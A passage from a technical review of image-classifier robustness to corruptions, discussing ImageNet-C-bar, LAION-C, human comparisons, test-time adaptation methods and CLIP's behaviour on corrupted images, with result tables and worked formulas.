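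They then trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations and compared the subset's MSD with the network's error on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation was above 0.6 (1 would mean the two orders were identical). It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression.

A second experiment makes it less likely that these correlations arise simply because a larger subset produces more varied pictures. The researchers drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, ranked them by closeness to the test corruptions, and trained networks on equally large sets of the closest and farthest ones. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, by about one percentage point at most. Networks trained on the farthest ones did about five points worse. Similarity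 therefore has an effect of its own, at least on small images.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If part of the gain from augmentation comes from similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions unlike the augmentations. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the pictures readable. They then assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each. On every candidate, an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.

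For each candidate, the researchers measured the distance from every corruption in it to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C. The ten corruptions that added most to this distance became ImageNet-C-bar. They include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, several kinds of patterned noise, sparkles, and the distortion seen through rippling water. The researchers fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they did not pick corruptions because particular methods failed on them.

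An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, so the two benchmarks are about equally hard for it. The published errors show how much of each method's improvement over that network disappeared on the new corruptions:

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share of gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 35 |
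| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 40 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 42 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 45 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 59 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 67 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 88 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, and ANT adds noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible. DeepAugment passes images through an image-processing network while disturbing the network's internal values. The three DeepAugment and ANT rows come from networks that other groups trained with different settings, so part of their gain may come from those settings.

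Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. ImageNet-C results alone would therefore mislead anyone choosing between them for a camera with unpredictable faults.

Even the averages on ImageNet-C-bar depend heavily on a few corruptions. All seven methods helped with "blue noise sample", which resembles impulse noise and perhaps should not have counted as dissimilar. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, the error rates of AutoAugment (57.3%) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) are barely lower than the ordinary network's (57.4%), though AugMix still has an advantage, at 54.3%. The strongest combination, DeepAugment with AugMix, reduced error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles.

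Similarity to the test corruptions does not explain every result. Stylized ImageNet lost two-thirds of its gain, although its repainted pictures look unlike any of them. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained damage, which is less common in the new benchmark. Five stronger models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss. A small vision transformer, for instance, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar.

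Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. In this comparison, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and researchers have used them repeatedly to choose methods. The benchmark's four development corruptions don't solve this, because they resemble the test corruptions. A better check would use held-out corruptions that differ from those used in development.

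Yang and colleagues tested their 2026 filter-selection method on both benchmarks. The table gives mCE for ResNet-50:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary recipe with filter selection | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix with filter selection | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Modern recipe with filter selection | 61.5 | 65.0 |

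Filter selection lowered mCE by 4.3 to 5.0 points on ImageNet-C but by no more than 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, where it slightly raised mCE when combined with AugMix. The modern recipe improved both scores by more than 10 points. AugMix improved the two scores about equally here, unlike in the 2021 results. Its effect evidently depends on the rest of the training, since this AugMix network scored 72.8 on ImageNet-C and the original one scored 68.4. A gain on ImageNet-C therefore may not carry over to dissimilar corruptions, and only testing on such corruptions can show whether it does.

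### Training on images from the web

A network trained on web photographs could have encountered the test corruptions without anyone adding them. The two networks of identical design that Orhan compared on ImageNet-P in 2019 also differed on ImageNet-C. The one trained only on ImageNet had an mCE of 66.6, while the one trained first on Instagram pictures had an mCE of 51.7. The largest Instagram-trained network, with 829 million parameters, reached 45.7.

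The networks have the same design, so the extra training caused the 14.9-point improvement, but the comparison can't show how. The network may have learned to recognise objects better in general, or it may have learned from blurred, noisy and filtered pictures on Instagram. Some evidence for general learning comes from Orhan's test of the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The Instagram-trained network based 39.1% of its decisions on shape and the ImageNet-trained one 25.9%, compared with 95.9% for people.

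Mintun and colleagues found no consistent loss across five models, one of which was the same Instagram-trained design. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, so it kept nearly all of its advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50. This suggests that the advantage did not come mainly from practice on the 15 test corruptions. However, people also add sparkles and patterns to the pictures they post online, so the new corruptions may not have been entirely new to this network either.

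Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures robustness to unseen corruptions in models trained on web data. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images with captions, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related ideas. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage.

The search shows that such pictures exist in the collection but not how common they are. Even a small number could matter, given how little impulse noise the networks needed in the mixture experiment. A low mCE from a web-trained model such as SigLIP 2 is still useful evidence of how well it handles blur or fog, but no longer good evidence of how it would handle corruptions it has never encountered.

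### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that they expected to be rare even in very large web collections. Each has five levels:

| Distortion | Change to the image | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Moves random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
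| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slightly bent lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs over the picture | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | Brightness shifted by 50 | Brightness shifted by 150 to 255 |

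(The paper describes the mosaic numbers both as tile sizes and as the number of tiles along each side. Only tile size fits the results, since accuracy falls as the number rises.)

The distortions test different abilities. Mosaic and stickers introduce misleading details from other photographs, so a model has to use the picture as a whole. Vertical lines and glitches destroy texture, and the geometric shapes make a model recognise an object from its visible parts.

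The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 photographs for each broad class, excluding any that contained objects from more than one. Applying six distortions at five levels to each photograph gives 131,040 test images. The researchers adjusted the distortion strengths so that, at level 5, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than chance (6.25%).

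They tested 58 image classifiers on the full set, and two commercial VLMs from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 of the images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels, in percent:

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
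| ViT-H | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

Training on web images did not guarantee a good score. Two medium-sized networks trained on LAION's images averaged 36.4% and 42.3%, while a vision transformer of similar size, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 47.1%. Larger web-trained networks averaged 54.8% to 57.8%. These comparisons are rough because the networks also differ in design and training, but size seems to matter as well as the source of the images.

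LAION-C ranks models much as ImageNet-C does. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66. If there are no ties, this means that both benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C therefore gives a fair idea of which models will do well on unfamiliar distortions, but it is unreliable for ranking models with close scores.

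Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C separates models better than other benchmarks do, because its scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on the others. But the 27-point figure includes scores from all intensity levels, and accuracy ranges from nearly perfect at the lowest to chance at the highest. Much of the spread therefore probably comes from differences between levels rather than between models.

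### Whether LAION-C is really unfamiliar

The search of LAION-400M showed that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar, but a search cannot easily prove that a distortion is absent. Li and colleagues offer two measurements to support their claim that LAION-C is less familiar. The first is of difficulty. Models do much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, as one would expect if LAION-C's distortions were newer to them.

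A corruption that is hard for a model is not necessarily new to it. A corruption can be hard because the model has never encountered it or because it has destroyed the information needed to name the object. For example, every classifier fails on a completely black picture, even though black pictures are not rare on the web.

The other measurement is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two image collections by the features a neural network computes from them. For a single feature with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, it is

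$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

If one collection has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is $9+1=10$. The full version does the same for many features at once and accounts for how they vary together. Using features from a CLIP model, the researchers found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

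The FID result agrees with the claim but has a similar weakness, because a stronger distortion can move an image's features further whether or not the distortion is familiar. Very heavily blurred images might be far from most web pictures even though blur is common. Subject matter must also account for part of both distances, since ImageNet's photographs are not a random sample of the web.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a large vision transformer trained on web images, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions:

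| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the further training removed about 70% of the errors. The images still contained the information needed to avoid those errors, but the model had not learned to use it. If its original training had included many similar pictures, the improvement would probably have been smaller. The experiment does not prove that such pictures were absent, because further training on a familiar corruption can also help.

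Some images have probably lost their label altogether. At level 5, the further-trained model was right on 47.7% of mosaics and only 14.3% of pictures with stickers, which cover about 92% of the object at that level. (The published figures for individual levels of the sticker test don't quite match its average, so the 14.3% is approximate.)

Li and colleagues note that the further-trained model probably relied on cues that people would not use. They ran the experiment to test whether the benchmark is solvable, and they ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. This restores the 2019 rule for a new set of distortions, which will also need replacing if pictures with similar distortions become common online.

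One objection to LAION-C is that its distortions, such as a dog made of tiny photographs, will not occur where models are used, for example in delivery robots or medical scanners. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial. They reply that web collections probably contain every realistic corruption, so only artificial ones can still be new. They add that deployed models do face unexpected inputs, and that LAION-C can stand in for these.

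The reply is reasonable if the aim is to measure how models handle the unexpected. But it assumes that success with mosaics and stickers predicts success with the unexpected images that models are given in use, and LAION-C does not test that assumption. ImageNet-C and LAION-C are best used for different purposes. For someone who knows that a camera will operate in fog, accuracy in fog is more useful than accuracy on mosaics and stickers, even if the model learned to handle fog from the web.

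### Two comparisons with people

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar distortions. Shen and colleagues had found a year earlier that no network matched people's accuracy over the whole range of corruption, and that people's lead was largest on blur. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Online study (2024) | Laboratory study (2025) |
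|---|---|---|
| Distortions | 14 common corruptions, mostly noise and blur | The six in LAION-C |
| People | 7,718, recruited online | 19 students |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds, then a noise pattern | 2.5 seconds |
| Main human figure | Average | Best person on each distortion |
| Models | 21 classifiers | 58 classifiers and two VLMs |

Participants in the laboratory study could look at each picture more than twelve times as long as those in the online study. They also sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen and could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the main comparison used the best of them. These conditions should have raised the human scores, so they cannot explain why models did better against people than in the online study. EVA-G's lead on LAION-C grows from 12.3 points to 20.5 when it is measured against the average participant instead.

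The best human scores are less certain than one might expect from 11,400 answers, because only about six people saw each distortion. Each participant answered 600 questions in ten blocks of 60, five per distortion, and so saw only two of the six distortions. The best-person row therefore combines scores from several people, and a larger group might well have included someone better.

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Eight of the 21 networks in the online study were versions of ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 tested on LAION-C also did far worse than people, at 19.9% against 47.0% for the average participant. Newer models do not fully explain the disagreement, though, because the online study included the largest DINOv2 and people were still more accurate at most levels of noise.

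The distortions probably account for much of the rest. The best people and the best models performed about equally well on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches. The models' large leads were on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. Li and colleagues suspect that some models guessed the object in sticker images from bits of background between the patches, which would explain how they succeeded when almost none of the object was visible.

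Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often a model and people are both right or both wrong about the same image, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. Actual agreement of 0.70 would then give a $\kappa$ of about 0.38. The models' values ranged from roughly 0 to 0.45, where 1 would mean identical mistakes. A model can therefore equal people's accuracy on LAION-C and still fail on pictures that people find easy.

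Familiarity matters for people too. Everyone has looked through a frosted window or at a blurred photograph, so the common corruptions in the online study were not new to its participants. The LAION-C distortions were new to almost everyone, and the laboratory participants practised on different distortions so that they could not get used to the test ones in advance. People's lead over models on blur may come partly from having seen it all their lives. Testing EVA-G on the blurred images from the online study would show how much newer models have narrowed that lead.

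## Models that adapt during the test

A model can also adapt to a corruption during the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for fixed networks, which label each image separately and do not change during the test. In test-time adaptation, a program updates the trained model on the unlabelled test images as they arrive. The benchmark then measures the model and the update method together, and the score can depend on the number and order of the images.

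### Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues argue that a fixed network's score understates how robust a model could be in many applications. A hospital scanner or a dirty camera on a production line often produces the same defect in image after image. Their method uses those images to correct the network's batch normalization.

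A batch-normalization layer subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. An ordinary network takes both from its training images and keeps them. Corruption can change the feature's mean and spread, so later layers receive values on the wrong scale. The method estimates the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ from $n$ corrupted images and mixes them with the training values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$:

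$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}.$$

The number $N$ sets how much weight the training values get, as if they came from $N$ images.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean photographs, and fog halves all its values, so both statistics become 1. If the feature's value is 4 on a clean photograph of a truck, its normalized value is $(4-2)/2=1$. In fog the value drops to 2, and normalizing with the clean statistics gives $(2-2)/2=0$, the value for an average picture. Using the fog statistics instead gives $(2-1)/1=1$, the same as on the clean photograph. With eight foggy images and $N=8$, the clean and fog statistics have equal weight, so the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 2.5. The normalized value is then about 0.32, which is only a partial correction.

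The method needs no labels and changes none of the network's learned weights. It lowered the mCE of every network in this table:

| Network | Fixed | Adapted on 8 images at a time | Adapted on thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

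The last column uses 50,000 images for the first network and 4,096 for the others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported a similar gain in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Their version raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, and they write that about 32 images are enough.

The gain disappeared for networks trained first on billions of Instagram pictures. One network's mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and the largest network got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many pictures had already removed the differences in mean and variance that the method corrects.

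### Minimizing entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and trained part of the network during the test. Their method makes predictions more confident, which it measures by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k).$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The researchers chose entropy because, on corrupted images, more confident predictions were more often correct.

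For each batch of test images, Tent does the following:

1. It calculates each feature's mean and standard deviation from the batch alone.
2. It normalizes the feature, multiplies it by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$, both learned in training.
3. It predicts a label for every image and averages the entropy of the predictions.
4. It changes every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

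These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The model predicts labels for the current batch before the update, so only later batches benefit from it.

Tent's error on ImageNet-C averaged 44.0% over all corruption types and levels, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C at level 5, Tent reduced error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Re-estimating statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, which accounts for most of the improvement. Tent can also increase error, as it did from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers.

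Low entropy does not guarantee correct answers, because a network that labels every image "bottle" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. The updates accumulate, so a long test gives the network more time to drift towards this kind of failure.

### Results at severity level 5

Most later studies of adaptation report only severity level 5, which the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes as the most challenging. New papers do the same partly to compare their results with older ones. Testing one level instead of five also reduces computation by four-fifths.

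Adaptation tends to help most at level 5. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested Tent at every level of CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.9% at level 1 and from 56.5% to 81.4% at level 5. Someone whose camera usually produces mild corruption should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the one at level 5.

Level-5 error is also on a different scale from mCE. A fixed ResNet-50 has an error of about 82% at level 5, an average error of about 61% over all five levels, and an mCE of 76.7. The survey lists these level-5 errors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

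| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed network | 82.0 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 65.2 |
| Tent | 62.5 |
| EATA | 58.8 |
| CoTTA | 56.2 |
| RMT | 54.8 |

EATA minimizes entropy only on selected images and penalizes large changes to the weights. CoTTA and RMT train the network to match a second copy of itself that changes more slowly. At level 5, Tent has an error of 62.5%, compared with 65.2% for re-estimated statistics. The 62.2 that re-estimated statistics achieved in 2020 is an mCE, so it isn't directly comparable with Tent's 62.5%.

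### Streams of changing corruptions

Researchers can restore the original network before each corruption type, so that each type is a separate test. *WISE-ATTA* reports results for this setup and for a continuous stream, in which the network moves from one corruption to the next without a reset. In a stream, damage from bad updates on foggy images carries over to the snowy images that follow.

In the usual stream, the 15 corruption types arrive one after another in a fixed order, with abrupt changes between them. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue that such streams are too short and vary too much in difficulty to show whether a method is stable. They built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), whose streams each have 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual stream.

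CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image, one after the other. Each corruption can have any strength from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 settings. To measure difficulty, the researchers tested a fixed ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every combination. The $15\times14$ ordered pairs of types and $21^2$ pairs of strengths required about 463 million corrupted images.

They then built streams that hold this network's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. A stream might begin with motion blur alone, at the strength that gives about 17%. Each step then either weakens the blur by 0.25 or strengthens Gaussian noise by 0.25, whichever keeps accuracy closer to 17%, until only noise remains. The noise then gives way to a third corruption in the same way. Each step in a stream lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. Three difficulties, three speeds and three orders of corruptions make 27 streams.

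Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the fixed network. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50, in percent:

| Method | Ordinary stream, level 5 | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
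| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is EATA without the penalty on weight changes. It was the second-best method on the ordinary stream, but its accuracy on CCC-Medium was 1.1%. Accuracy did not collapse with re-estimated statistics, because that method starts afresh with each batch and accumulates no updates.

RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It did best on all four tests. Resets do little harm because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, a fifth of the 64,000 between resets. The interval also had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% on ImageNet-C's four development corruptions for intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches.

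EATA's stability depended on the network. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, it scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% the network scored without adaptation, while RDumb scored 50.2%. RDumb also scored below the unadapted network with one of the nine networks tested, a Swin transformer, reaching 8.0% on CCC-Hard against 9.3%.

Tent's error is 62.5% in the survey but 84.4% on the ordinary stream of Press and colleagues, which is worse than no adaptation. Stream length probably explains much of the gap, since the survey describes ImageNet-C streams with 5,000 images per corruption type, while the other stream has 50,000. RDumb, which periodically resets the model, is missing from the survey's ImageNet-C results. Its error on the longer stream was 53.5%, slightly lower than the survey's best result. A new method should therefore have to beat periodic resets to count as progress in long-term adaptation.

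An original CCC stream has about 117,000 batches of 64 images, but some later tests are much shorter. *RDumb++* (2026) compares reset strategies on nine CCC-Medium streams of 1 million images each, and the long-stream test in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* has 256 batches. A method that collapses slowly could pass both shorter tests.

### Single images, ordered classes and mixed corruptions

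*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls a test "mild" if every batch has one corruption type and well-shuffled classes. In "wild" tests, images arrive singly, the balance of classes shifts, or several corruptions are mixed. Each of these conditions removes something the methods of 2020 relied on.

With a single image, Tent can lower entropy just by becoming more confident in the class it already ranks first, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs batches. Re-estimating the statistics can still help with one image, because a layer can average a feature over all positions in it. With $N=16$, adapting to one image at a time lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Without the training values, re-estimation needed about eight images to beat the fixed network.

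When test images arrive grouped by class, normalizing each batch by its own statistics can remove useful information. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 across ordinary photographs, but averages 6 in photographs of dogs. In a varied batch, a typical dog has a normalized value of $(6-2)/2=2$. In a batch containing only dogs, the mean is 6, so the same dog gets 0, the value an average photograph would get in a varied batch. Video often produces such single-class batches. The survey attributes part of RMT's success on CIFAR-10-C to large batches of 200 independently drawn images.

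*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) combines two of these difficulties by adapting to one image at a time, both on shuffled streams and on streams that present all the images of one class before the next. Its method checks for collapse by storing one representative of each class and measuring the share that the model assigns to a single class. For a model with 1,000 classes that has not collapsed, that share is one in 1,000, whatever the order of the images. The share rises if the model gives many classes the same label.

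Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruption types and levels of ImageNet-C together. Adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error on these mixed images only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a reduction of about 11 points when each batch had one type and level. If fog halves a feature and another corruption doubles it, no single mean and standard deviation can correct both. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which calculates its statistics within each image, had a lower error of 57.3% on the shuffled images without adapting. When the corruptions were tested separately, its mCE was 72.4, worse than the adapted network's 62.2.

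### Whether an adapted score counts as robustness

Schneider and colleagues want every paper that uses ImageNet-C to report adapted scores as well as fixed ones. They argue that adapted accuracy matters in practice. For example, if a scanner gives every image the same defect, a hospital cares about the model's accuracy after it has adjusted to that defect. They also argue that the corrupted images must still contain the features the network needs, because otherwise a correction as small as rescaling would not help.

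The case against adaptation is that ImageNet-C was meant to test unfamiliar corruptions, and an adapted network has already been adjusted using images with the test corruption, though without labels. The network may also adapt too late. ETA reached its best accuracy after 12,500 images, which would take about three and a half hours to collect with a camera that takes one picture a second, and a car entering fog needs correct predictions immediately. This delay is much less of a problem for re-estimated statistics, since 32 images provide most of their benefit.

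Test results are also a less reliable guide to performance in use when a model adapts, because the model keeps changing after the test. A hospital's adapting network may be worse a month after it was tested. According to the survey, adaptation scores should not be read as general measures of the ability to adapt, because the usual tests have a fixed list and order of corruptions.

Some methods also get labels from people. *WISE-ATTA* requests the correct label for at most one image in every two batches of 64. Even with so few labels, its score can't be fairly compared with a fixed network's.

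An adapted score is fair evidence of robustness for a system that will adapt to a similar stream of images in use. It is weak evidence of the same network's robustness without adaptation, and the two scores can rank networks differently. In the results from 2020, ANT had a better mCE than AugMix when both networks were fixed, 63.4 against 65.3. After adaptation, AugMix was ahead, 51.0 against 53.6. AugMix would be the better choice for a scanner with a constant defect, and ANT for a service that receives unrelated pictures from many users.

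## Image-text models with corrupted images or corrupted text

The classifiers tested so far choose from a list of classes fixed in training. Image-text models take their classes, questions or instructions as text, so typing errors and rewording can affect them, as can noise and blur in the image.

### How CLIP labels a corrupted image

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose overall length is 1. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a truck" for every class. CLIP then picks the class $y$ whose text embedding $t_y$ best matches the image embedding $z$:

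$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; z^\top t_y.$$

CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP does this well on clean images but that its accuracy drops notably under ImageNet-C's corruptions.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, looked for the cause in the image embeddings. They measured how far apart the classes lie and how widely the images of each class scatter. If $\bar z_c$ is the average embedding of the $N_c$ images in class $c$, $\bar z$ is the average of all images, and there are $C$ classes, the two measures are

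$$V_{\text{inter}}=\frac1C\sum_{c}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2,\qquad V_{\text{intra}}=\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2.$$

The spread of image embeddings between classes and the spread within them both fell as severity rose, for every corruption type. The embeddings of foggy pictures, for example, become more alike whatever the pictures show. Across 76 settings of CIFAR-100-C (15 corruption types at five severity levels, plus clean images), accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the spread between classes and at 0.86 with the spread within them.

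A simplified model with two classes shows how this can happen. An embedding contains features of the class, with squared length $\|\mu\|^2$, and features unrelated to it, such as the background, with squared length $d_{\text{irr}}$. A corruption of strength $s$ adds one pattern $\delta$ to every image, and random noise of size $d_{\text{noise}}$. Because CLIP rescales the result to length 1, the spreads for a large sample are

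$$V_{\text{inter}}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{T},\qquad V_{\text{intra}}=\frac{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}{T},\qquad T=\|\mu\|^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\big(\|\delta\|^2+d_{\text{noise}}\big).$$

If $\|\mu\|^2=20$, $d_{\text{irr}}=60$, $\|\delta\|^2=100$ and $d_{\text{noise}}=20$, the spread without corruption is 0.25 between classes and 0.75 within them. At $s=1$, $T$ rises from 80 to 200 and the spreads fall to 0.10 and 0.40. If the corruption added only noise and no common pattern, the spread within classes would rise to 0.80. The measured spread within classes fell, so Bao and colleagues infer that the image encoder records the corruption as a feature shared by all the corrupted pictures.

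The shared feature can change the label CLIP gives an image. Suppose a clean picture of a truck scores 0.30 for "truck" and 0.24 for "ship". Fog halves both scores, and the feature for fog adds 0.02 to "truck" and 0.08 to "ship", perhaps because many captioned pictures of ships are foggy. The scores are now 0.17 for "truck" and 0.20 for "ship", so CLIP labels the truck a ship.

Higher severity lowers both spread and accuracy, so the correlation of 0.98 does not prove that shrinking spread causes the errors. A better test is to increase the spread and see whether accuracy recovers. Bao and colleagues' adaptation method, Mint, increases the spread at test time by adjusting scales in CLIP's normalization layers. It groups images by CLIP's predicted labels and keeps a running average for each class, since a batch of a few dozen images from 1,000 classes rarely has more than one image of a given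 class. They report that Mint beat earlier adaptation methods for CLIP in every setting, which supports their explanation.

### Differences between CLIP models

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 image classifiers trained without text. The CLIP models did better than expected from their overall accuracy on six of ten natural variations, including unusual colour, texture and size. They did worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible.

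Tu and colleagues' corruption test is narrower, covering CLIP models trained on LAION's web images and six corruptions that account for scene depth, such as fog that is thicker over distant objects. They plotted accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy and fitted one line to models with convolutional image encoders, such as ResNets, and another to models with vision transformers. The line for convolutional encoders was steeper, especially at high severity, and they conclude that these encoders are more robust.

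A steeper line does not always mean higher accuracy. Suppose corrupted accuracy is 1.2 times clean accuracy minus 40 points for one group, and 0.8 times clean accuracy minus 10 points for the other. The first group is ahead only when clean accuracy is above 75%. Some of the published scores show how small the difference can be:

| Image encoder | Training images | Average accuracy on seven ImageNet test sets (%) | Accuracy on the six corruptions at level 5 (%) |
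|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | LAION-2B | 64 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | LAION-2B | 64 | 34 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 70 | 40 |
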